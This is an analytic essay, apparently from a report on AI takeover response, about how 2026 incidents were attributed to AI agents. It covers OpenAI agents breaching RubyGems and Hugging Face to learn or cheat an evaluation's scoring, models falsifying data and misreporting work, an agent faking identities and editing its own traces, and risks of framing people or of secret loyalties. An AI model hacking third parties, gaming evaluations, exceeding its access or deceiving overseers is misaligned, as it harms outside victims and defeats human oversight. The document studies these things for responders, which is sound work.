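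Most of Socket's advice was sound whoever was behind the attack. It recommended removing the packages, revoking the keys and blocking uploads from systems that had no reason to publish. But Edwards also told defenders to search for how the program got in, because he assumed that someone had planted it on victims' computers. Kitts and colleagues later found that the agents had run code on the servers of a documentation site. A company that followed Edwards's advice could have spent days looking for a nonexistent intruder.

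### How the Nightingale Collective identified the agents

Kitts and colleagues worked entirely from the public packages. They ran some of them through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which rated them as 100% AI-generated. They note that this suggests a swarm of agents but doesn't connect the swarm to any company.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as their author. The first of these names appeared on 8 May, three days before anyone raised an alarm. Responders could not have identified the source from this label alone, because anyone could have used it, including an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI.

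The better evidence came from a second incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and turned it into a message board. OpenAI had acknowledged that incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agents on RubyGems accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki. The May packages mostly fetched other files, but these were of a similar kind and were fetched by the same methods. In addition, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison found this overlap the most convincing part of the case. The wiki analysis had come out only the week before, so nobody outside OpenAI could have made the comparison in May.

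OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but without their chain of thought, Kitts and colleagues couldn't say why the agents had chosen such a roundabout method. The agents had also tried to steal other users' access keys, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of benign tasks. The RubyGems team said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained keys this way, but Kitts and colleagues couldn't rule it out entirely, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. An agent can use harmful means to complete a harmless task, so OpenAI's description of the tasks may be accurate but reveal little about how dangerous the agents were.

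### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face recognised within days that its intruder was AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system ran from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company didn't know which model was behind the attack, but suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

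A developer had in fact lost control of its own models during a test, whereas both of these explanations involve an outside attacker using the AI. Hugging Face was right about the kind of intruder but mistaken about the likely source, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI described its side of the investigation in an August technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of its security tools alerted staff to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but they did not at first connect the alert to the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone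 might have meant that OpenAI was another victim, but the two findings together were hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were the attacker.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

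The agents' motive remained unclear for longer. Hugging Face later concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation by obtaining its solutions, in a passage quoted by Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents from breaking into another company to learn how to score well.

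Less is known about the Medicare case. California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the Australian government first learned of the alleged access from the report in September, its officials had no chance until then to replace credentials or check what the agents had taken.

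### How long detection and attribution took

| Incident | First activity | Detection | Attribution to OpenAI | From first activity to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May | 11 May, by Mend.io | 11 September, by the Nightingale Collective | 129 days |
| Medicare portal | June | By September | By September | Roughly two to four months |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by both companies together | 9 days |

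The RubyGems maintainers noticed the attack after six days, and it took another 123 days to find out whose agents were responsible. The agents were so noisy that the maintainers detected them fairly quickly, but tracing them was slow because the useful evidence was inside OpenAI, which apparently wasn't looking for it. In July the agents set off an alarm at OpenAI while Hugging Face was still investigating, so staff at the two companies could compare what they had found. Without that alarm, Hugging Face might have waited as long as RubyGems did to learn the source.

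The nine-day figure also depends on the start date. The Straits Times reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May. He and other researchers stressed that there was no sign of a breach at that point. Counting from 13 May, attribution took 68 days.

A wider sample gives a similar figure. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. A company may know the source for weeks before it tells anyone, so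 the time to disclosure doesn't show how long attribution took. The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has found or made public, so the true median is probably longer.

In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical, months after they happened. According to the California complaint, filed on 16 November, OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI reported that number itself, and it doesn't mean 80 separate cyberattacks.

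### What worked without attribution

Closing registrations at RubyGems was a holding measure, a reversible step that limits damage whatever the cause while responders are still trying to identify it. Newcomers had to wait four days to open an account, but existing accounts, packages and installations kept working as before. The maintainers planned to reopen once they had tightened the limits on creating accounts and added a firewall, so neither closing nor reopening depended on finding the culprit. The flood stopped within about a day of the closure, which suggests the measure worked, though the training run could have moved on to other tasks at the same time.

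Hugging Face also contained its intrusion without knowing the source. It closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Working out what the agents had done was harder. Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. In a takeover, responders would have another reason to keep such a model ready, because they might suspect the commercial model of being involved in the attack.

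These measures protected the two targets but didn't stop the source. RubyGems could delete packages, but it couldn't stop the training run that produced them, and 83 more arrived in June. Agents in other OpenAI runs were still active after Hugging Face began cleaning up, and on 19 July some of them regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

Only OpenAI could stop the runs, and only after it had connected the attacks with its own agents. Soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, it stopped the evaluation involved. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It had still missed another saved version from the same family, which staff found and shut down on 29 July.

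Outsiders may learn more about such runs in future. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. An outside evaluator could notice agents attacking a third party even if OpenAI's staff missed it, though evaluators still depend on OpenAI for access.

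### Whether an earlier warning would have prevented the July attack

No one has shown that correct attribution in May would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but several people argue that earlier detection could have. Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that catching the probing of 13 May could have prevented the much larger incident. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective called the same activity a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

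California's attorney general makes a similar allegation in arguing that OpenAI is to blame. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence for the argument. In May, agents in its training runs began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The research agents that started doing this again in July had gone through training during that period. Stopping those runs in May could plausibly have kept the later agents from learning the behavior, but nobody has tested this by training the same model without that experience.

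There is also reason for doubt, because OpenAI staff knew several times that the agents were their own and didn't stop them for long. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Incident response leaders still didn't understand what the messages between agents meant, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

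## When a misaligned AI's takeover is blamed on people

OpenAI eventually confirmed that its own agents had attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face. Responders to a takeover by misaligned AI might not get such clear confirmation. The developer may not realise that its system is responsible, and responders under pressure to name someone may blame a person, a company or a foreign state.

### How the error unfolds

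In the earlier hypothetical, a logistics company's agents copied themselves to rented servers and paid for them through a supplier's account. Police follow the payments and arrest the supplier's finance manager, who knew the password and can't explain the transfers. They seize the servers listed on her invoices but don't look for copies anywhere else, because they think the case is fraud. The agents at the company keep their permissions and carry on working.

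The investigators probably also need AI to get through the evidence. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No team of detectives could read that many, so the police ask the logistics company's own system to summarise its logs, which means the real culprit is helping to prepare the case against someone else.

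Developers already rely on their models in a similar way. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's complaint that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it didn't believe the model was deceptive enough to invalidate its evidence. Anthropic may well have been right, but police officers who think they are investigating a fraud wouldn't ask whether a model's deception had invalidated their evidence.

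Suppose the suspicious payments then stop for a month, perhaps because the agents have all the servers they need. The police take the credit, the company restores the permissions it had suspended, and the monitoring team goes back to normal hours. When the activity resumes, fewer people are watching, and the officials who announced the arrest have a reason not to reopen the case.

The stakes are higher if the suspect is a foreign state. In RAND's exercise, participants regarded the attack as an act of war if China was behind it. A government that retaliated on such a mistaken belief would harm an innocent country, which might strike back.

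### How a person becomes the suspect

Responders may assume that a human caused the damage, even if the AI does nothing to mislead them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "instinctive temptation to look for a human scapegoat", because people can't conventionally hold an artificial system responsible for its intentions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the related tendency to put too much responsibility on the human operator nearest to a failure.

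People don't always blame machines less than humans, though. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites two earlier experiments on automated driving. In one, participants blamed the automated driver less than the human driver when both had made mistakes. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more. But participants in both experiments knew that a machine was involved, unlike the analyst who took the RubyGems agents' code for an experienced programmer's work.

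A person can also look guilty because the AI used stolen credentials to work through their accounts, or paid or persuaded them to do something, even if it didn't intend anyone else to take the blame. This has partly happened already. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents compromised accounts on other online services besides Hugging Face. The account holders' names would appear in those services' logs. In a separate British test, one agent left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did so. An investigator could easily mistake several agents sharing an account for one person. Some intermediaries will knowingly help the AI, but then people and AI are taking over together, and arresting the people is part of the right response.

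Deliberately framing someone would require much more of the system. It would have to recognise that investigators are looking for a culprit, choose a plausible suspect, and forge records that investigators trust. The false story would also have to match records the system can't reach, such as a phone company's or a door camera's. Finally, the system would need a reason to frame someone rather than keep quiet. Researchers have tested some of these abilities separately.

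### Models that lie about their own work

Models quite often misreport what they have done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether models make misleading claims at the end of a coding task, such as reporting a check they never ran. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such claims. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, the newer model.

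Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task on AI welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. This behavior under questioning matters more for an investigation than the original lie, because detectives would want to question the system too.

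Apollo didn't find the low rate very reassuring, because at maximum reasoning effort Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples, and the model might behave differently outside a test. Investigators also can't rely on the chain of thought to expose a lie, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there.

One behavior comes closer to planting evidence. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives examples of dishonesty that appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's completions. In one, the model inserted a vulnerability into code and then "discovered" it. A manager who saw only the discovery might blame whichever programmer had last worked on the file. Still, the most likely reason for such a trick is to make the model's work look better, and the summary lists no instances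 of long-term strategic deception.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of models acting deceptively in September, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). So models do lie about their own actions, but falsely claiming to have run a test is still far from falsely accusing a person of theft.

### Casting suspicion on others

Games with hidden roles are the nearest thing to an experiment on false accusations. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and the rest are villagers, who try to work out whom to eliminate. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models play 200 seven-player games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. They then put 40 open-weight models in a villager's position and asked them to rate how each message changed their beliefs,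 from −3 to +3, with positive numbers meaning more suspicion.

Wolves were nearly as convincing as villagers. A direct accusation raised observers' suspicion of its target by 0.74 points on average when a wolf made it and by 0.98 when a villager did. A wolf's accusation also made observers slightly less suspicious of the wolf, by 0.34 points. When observers already trusted the accuser, accusations from wolves and villagers had almost the same effect (0.96 and 0.94 points). Models with at least 30 billion parameters did resist wolves they already distrusted.

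Investigators should worry about trust here, because an AI system that has served an agency well for two years would start with a lot of it. However, Yang and colleagues measured only how AI models with at most 120 billion parameters reacted as listeners. So the study is more relevant to AI tools that sort evidence than to detectives or the most capable models.

Such games also don't show that a model would accuse someone unprompted. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) uses Avalon, a similar game, and its prompt tells evil players to pretend to be good and create confusion, so a model that misleads others is playing as instructed. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) adds that models' social behavior can depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the model family.

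Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.6 is somewhat closer to the logistics agents and their delivery score. The model seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when testers told it to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

AI systems can also misdirect blame without any motive. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), researchers planted defects at different points in a chain of AI agents and examined which link the agents blamed for each one. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small, older model, named the first link in 95% of episodes. Its answers carried about 2% of the information needed to locate the source, compared with about 31% for Claude's. The agents could have left the answer blank, but did so in only 0.2 to 0.3% of the cases they escalated. The researchers considered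 and rejected the explanation that the agents were trying to clear themselves. An investigator who asked such a system for a culprit would nearly always get an answer, and it would usually be the same one wherever the fault lay.

### The closest real cases

In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people to help it attack a software project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the case in its *Incident Report* that August. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

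The most serious incident lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but a human maintainer still rejected the code.

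An outside investigator would have seen a group of developers vouching for one another, which looks a lot like a human conspiracy. But the identities belonged to no real people, and the agent used them to get its code approved, not to give investigators a culprit. AISI says no one told the agent to deceive people and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a hard task. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed the situation was fictional.

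AISI later put Astra into simulations of similar challenges, and Astra also created fake identities there. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly.

On 18 July an Anthropic model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, posing as someone who might know about the case. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model was running a test on randomly selected websites. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who vet tips. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The model was not attempting a takeover, but the case shows that an AI system can invent a witness's tip and submit it to a real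 police force without its developer noticing for two months.

*Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had tested that model in a scenario meant to tempt it into framing someone for financial crimes. According to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because the model often recognized the scenario as a test.

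No documented case shows an AI system framing a real person to protect a takeover. Anthropic investigated its models' intrusions into other organisations and found two recurring problems, neither of which was an attempt to shift blame. The models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

### Planted evidence at the 2018 Winter Olympics

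People have successfully planted evidence of this kind. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware took down the Wi-Fi, the Games' website and other systems. Security researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and within days had found similarities to the work of several known groups. Suspicion fell variously on North Korea, China and Russia.

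The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called the Rich header, that lists the versions of the tools used to build it. The header in part of the Olympic malware exactly matched one from a Lazarus program.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found that the header didn't match the program. The header recorded an older version of Microsoft's tools than the one that had produced the code, so someone must have copied it from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this in March, about a month after the attack. The Washington Post had reported in late February that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies, so the forgery probably misled outside researchers more than governments. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence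 agency, with crimes that included this attack.

Kim Jong Un's sister had attended the ceremony, and athletes from the two Koreas had marched in together. If South Korea had wrongly blamed the North and retaliated, it could have ended this thaw in relations.

The forgery in Olympic Destroyer failed because the attackers replaced one record and left another that contradicted it. An AI system that controlled a company's logs could make those logs agree with one another, and investigators would then have to look for a contradiction in records the system didn't control. Olympic Destroyer was the work of people, so it doesn't show that an AI would attempt the same thing.

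### Whether an AI would do better to stay silent

Framing someone may be a bad idea for a misaligned AI, because it gives investigators more to check than offering no culprit would. Each forged record could contradict a real one, and the accused person will deny the charge, produce an alibi and hire a lawyer.

The incidents of 2026 mostly support this argument. The RubyGems agents are not known to have tried to incriminate anyone, yet they went unidentified for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together to conceal what they had done, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, but they have not been shown to have framed anyone either. In AISI's test, the agent's attempt to disguise its internet traffic set off the alarm, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

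The argument weakens once an investigation has begun. A false culprit can hardly reduce the risk of discovery when nobody is looking, because that risk is already low. But investigators who know that someone has stolen computing power will keep looking until they have an answer, and a plausible suspect could stop them. The AISI agent's behavior fits this pattern, though it is only one case. It tried to cover its tracks and fake independent approval after a real person had challenged its code. A false trail also needs to last only as long as the takeover. The forged header misled some researchers for about a month, and an AI that was already spreading might need no longer than that.

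A misaligned AI would therefore probably keep quiet at first and have more reason to frame someone as investigators got closer. But responders can wrongly blame a person without the AI taking any of these risks, if they assume a human is responsible or trust the name on an account. These are more likely causes of the error than deliberate framing.

### Signs that the suspects are the wrong ones

Each of these signs has at least one other explanation, so investigators should look for several together.

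| Sign | Why it may point to a misaligned AI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity continues at the same pace after the arrests | The suspects weren't running it | Accomplices are still free, or the suspects had set up automatic jobs |
| The evidence against a suspect reached investigators only through AI systems | One of those systems could have altered or invented it | The agency uses AI to process all its evidence, and the originals say the same thing |
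| A suspect's account was active while the suspect was in custody | An agent had the credentials | Another person had them, or the suspect had authorised an ordinary agent |
| The suspects gained nothing, and the money went on computing power | The agents needed servers, not cash | The suspects were working for someone whom investigators haven't found |
| Important witnesses or accomplices exist only online | An AI system invented them | Human fraudsters also use false names |
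| Clues that are easy to copy match a known culprit, but other details contradict them | An AI system planted the clues | A human attacker planted them, as in 2018 |

If the activity stops after an arrest, that is much weaker evidence that police have the right person than continued activity would be that they don't. If police had arrested someone on the day RubyGems closed registrations, the lull that followed would have seemed to confirm that they had the right person, until the agents came back.

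## When a human power grab is blamed on a rogue AI

The attacks of 2026 showed that AI agents can do serious damage without being told to, so someone trying to seize power can blame a rogue AI more believably than he could have a few years earlier. Officials who believe him will try to contain the AI systems, while he stays in office and may even run the containment.

No one has documented a case of a human power grab being blamed on a rogue AI. The evidence consists of an analysis of how people might use AI to seize power, some early experiments, and past emergencies in which leaders gained powers and kept them.

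*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that would make a coup easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was far beyond any model at the time.

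### AI systems that obey one leader

A coup has always needed people to carry it out, though sometimes very few. Davidson and colleagues mention the 60 troops who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups succeed only if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. In a stable democracy, soldiers and officials would probably refuse to help with a coup, but a leader who has replaced them with obedient AI systems doesn't need their help.

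Those systems could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they went into service. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots as tensions rise with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but no one decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

Suppose the defence minister from the earlier example has postponed the election, and his ministry's drones are circling parliament. He tells the cabinet that the drones have gone rogue, and his colleagues demand a shutdown. The order goes to the defence ministry because it operates the drones. The minister grounds them for the evening and has AI systems at the courts and the interior ministry switched off as a precaution. He puts the drones back into service after his own staff have inspected them.

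Engineers who think an AI system has gone rogue will probably retrain it to follow instructions more reliably. But these drones were following the minister's instructions, and retraining would make them even less likely to refuse.

Davidson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want military AI to refuse orders that would help a coup, and no one person to control enough of it to stage one. They acknowledge that people may not trust AI to judge whether an order is legal. Someone worried about misaligned AI would also have good reason to object, since a weapon that can disobey its commander is part of what they fear.

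### AI systems with a secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if a hidden disposition to serve one person or group has been built into it. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems already did most of the company's research, the executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the armed forces were using a system loyal to him.

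An auditor who caught a secretly loyal AI lying about its aims could easily mistake it for a misaligned one. The deception looks similar whether it emerged by accident in training or someone put it there. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) reports that xAI called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The explanation is plausible, but users couldn't have confirmed it from the answers alone.

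The diagnosis determines whom the company investigates. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) names both insiders and misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model. A company could dismiss an insider and report him to the police, whereas it would probably retrain or retire a misaligned AI. If the company only retrains the model, the insider keeps his job and his access to the next one. Retraining may not fix the first model either, because researchers don't yet know whether they can remove a model's loyalty to someone without knowing what triggers it.

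An insider might escape attention even after auditors discover whom the model favours. Models have many quirks, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a simple preference for one employee might lead a company to investigate the model further but not the employee. A loyalty that seemed designed to avoid detection would be more incriminating for the employee.

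The same essay explains how investigators could distinguish an installed loyalty from accidental misalignment. Someone who installs a loyalty has to change the training data, the code or the model itself, which is likely to leave traces in logs and edit records. Accidental misalignment needs no such intervention. Investigators should therefore copy the training records before anyone retrains the model, though an executive under suspicion may control them.

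In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. Audits rarely detected the loyalty, but they did somewhat better when the auditors knew whom it served. This is mildly encouraging because, according to the essay on schemer motivations, few people are in a position to benefit from a secret loyalty, so auditors could test for each of them in turn.

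It is also uncertain how soon anyone could carry out the more ambitious version. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. One is that the person can train the AI to be loyal in the way he intends, which may fail if the model doesn't understand his goals well enough. A deceptive model discovered today is therefore more likely to be misaligned by accident than secretly loyal, but this could change within a few generations of models.

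### Exclusive access to the most capable AI

A small group could also gain an advantage simply by having much better AI than everyone else. Companies tend to restrict capabilities as they become more dangerous, but Davidson and colleagues doubt that the restrictions would bind the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access in order to work faster, and a head of state could demand it for national security. The group might also conceal how capable its systems were.

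A government that believed a rogue AI was loose would probably restrict access further. It might suspend public models, license the remaining ones, and merge the leading developers into one secure project. These measures are reasonable against a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce the pressure to race and make it harder for an AI to copy itself to outside machines.

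But if the person seizing power is a senior official in that project, he keeps his AI while his rivals and the public lose theirs. No outside auditor would know enough about the project's methods to check its models for secret loyalties. The government would also have no second supplier whose systems could monitor the project's. So Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising unless other risks make it necessary, but an official who blames a rogue AI would invoke that exception.

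### A rogue AI as a pretext

A leader could falsely blame a rogue AI to gain new powers. *AI-enabled coups* describes a fictional scenario in which a head of state uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, a foreign power gets the blame, and he invokes emergency powers.

For officials trying to seize power, a rogue AI would in some ways be a more convenient culprit than a foreign government, which would deny the charge and whose allies might produce evidence in its defence. No one has a comparable interest in clearing an AI system. The officials would also have a plausible reason to keep the evidence secret, since technical details might help other attackers. If the attacks stopped, they could claim that the AI was hiding and that they still needed their emergency powers.

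The lie could be exposed, though, because an AI system has to run on somebody's computers, and the owner may have records that contradict the official account. Two companies identified the source of the July attack by comparing their findings. A leader telling this lie would have to prevent that kind of comparison.

Someone attempting a power grab might not have to stage an attack. On the night of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, fire gutted the main chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament building. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, at the scene, and Nazi leaders said the fire was the signal for a communist uprising. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, the press and assembly. It removed legal protections against arbitrary detention and let the national government take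 over the German states. Police arrested thousands of communists. The decree applied "until further notice" and remained in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

A court convicted van der Lubbe of setting the fire and acquitted the four other communists on trial with him. Most historians think he acted alone, as Fritz Tobias argued in detail around 1960. Others, including Benjamin Carter Hett, think he must have had help, most likely from Nazi stormtroopers.

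The Reichstag fire is a useful precedent whether or not the Nazis set it. If they did, they created their own pretext. If van der Lubbe acted alone, they used one man's real crime to suppress a whole party and everyone's civil liberties. A leader could exploit a real attack by misaligned AI agents in the same way. Responders would then be right about what caused the attack and still miss the takeover.

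### Democracies under emergency powers

The Reichstag fire is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens when a government takes emergency powers. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that their democratic institutions were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. For example, if a democracy had a 10% chance of declining in a given period without a state of emergency, it would have about a 16% chance with one, so most democracies in this example would not decline in either case.

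The estimate doesn't show that the emergencies caused the decline. Governments choose when to declare them, and a leader who is already weakening the courts may be more likely to declare one. The war, insurgency or other crisis that prompted the declaration could also harm democracy by itself. Lührmann and Rooney recognise this when they compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse.

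Turkey shows how hard it is to tell whether a state of emergency causes democratic decline or accompanies a decline already under way. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years, during which voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency. Lührmann and Rooney wrote in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that international observers no longer considered Turkey democratic. But many observers had worried about Turkish democracy well before the coup attempt.

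Emergency powers could plausibly harm democracy. Lührmann and Rooney's revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), argues that they let a leader erode institutions "while maintaining the illusion of constitutional legitimacy". However, they may matter less than other factors. Of the three ways terrorism might weaken democracy that it considers, *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively gives more weight to the growth of a repressive state and to populist politics than to emergency powers. It also warns that the evidence linking terrorism to weaker democracy is thin.

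Leaders can also seize power without formally declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Responders who watched only for a declared emergency would miss this kind of power grab.

None of the emergencies in Lührmann and Rooney's data was a response to a rogue AI, so the 59% figure can't be applied to that kind of emergency. It still gives responders a reason to ask who will hold any new powers, even if they are fairly sure the AI threat is real.

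### Whether OpenAI blamed its models for its own decisions

People can shift responsibility to an AI system without attempting a takeover. In July 2026, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI was doing this in its account of the attack on Hugging Face. The company said its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had reached the internet without human direction.

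Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that describing the attack as an AI acting on its own eased some of the pressure on the company. He said people had decided to switch off particular safeguards, and the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt. According to OpenAI, those instructions called for "complex attack paths". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, was more struck by what the models had done without instructions, especially their apparently independent choice of Hugging Face as a target. He called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for cyber operations.

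Cools is right about the human decisions. OpenAI reduced the guardrails, told the models to attack, and relied on a testing environment that didn't contain them. OpenAI's own report describes earlier warnings, which strengthen the case against the company. But Cools goes too far in suggesting that the models simply followed their prompt, because no one is known to have told them to break into another company.

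METR's August findings supported Shea-Blymyer's point about autonomy, but a high degree of autonomy doesn't excuse the developer. In Shea-Blymyer's analogy, someone tells a student to do bad things, locks the room and leaves for the weekend. Even if the student's escape is ingenious, that person is still responsible for leaving.

So the two men were mostly answering different questions, one about responsibility and the other about what the models could do. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. In a takeover, however, an official could switch off the safeguards on purpose, call the result a test, and later say the AI had escaped. Responders who accept that an AI system acted without orders should still find out who removed its restrictions and why.

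### Whether a shutdown would also disarm the plotters
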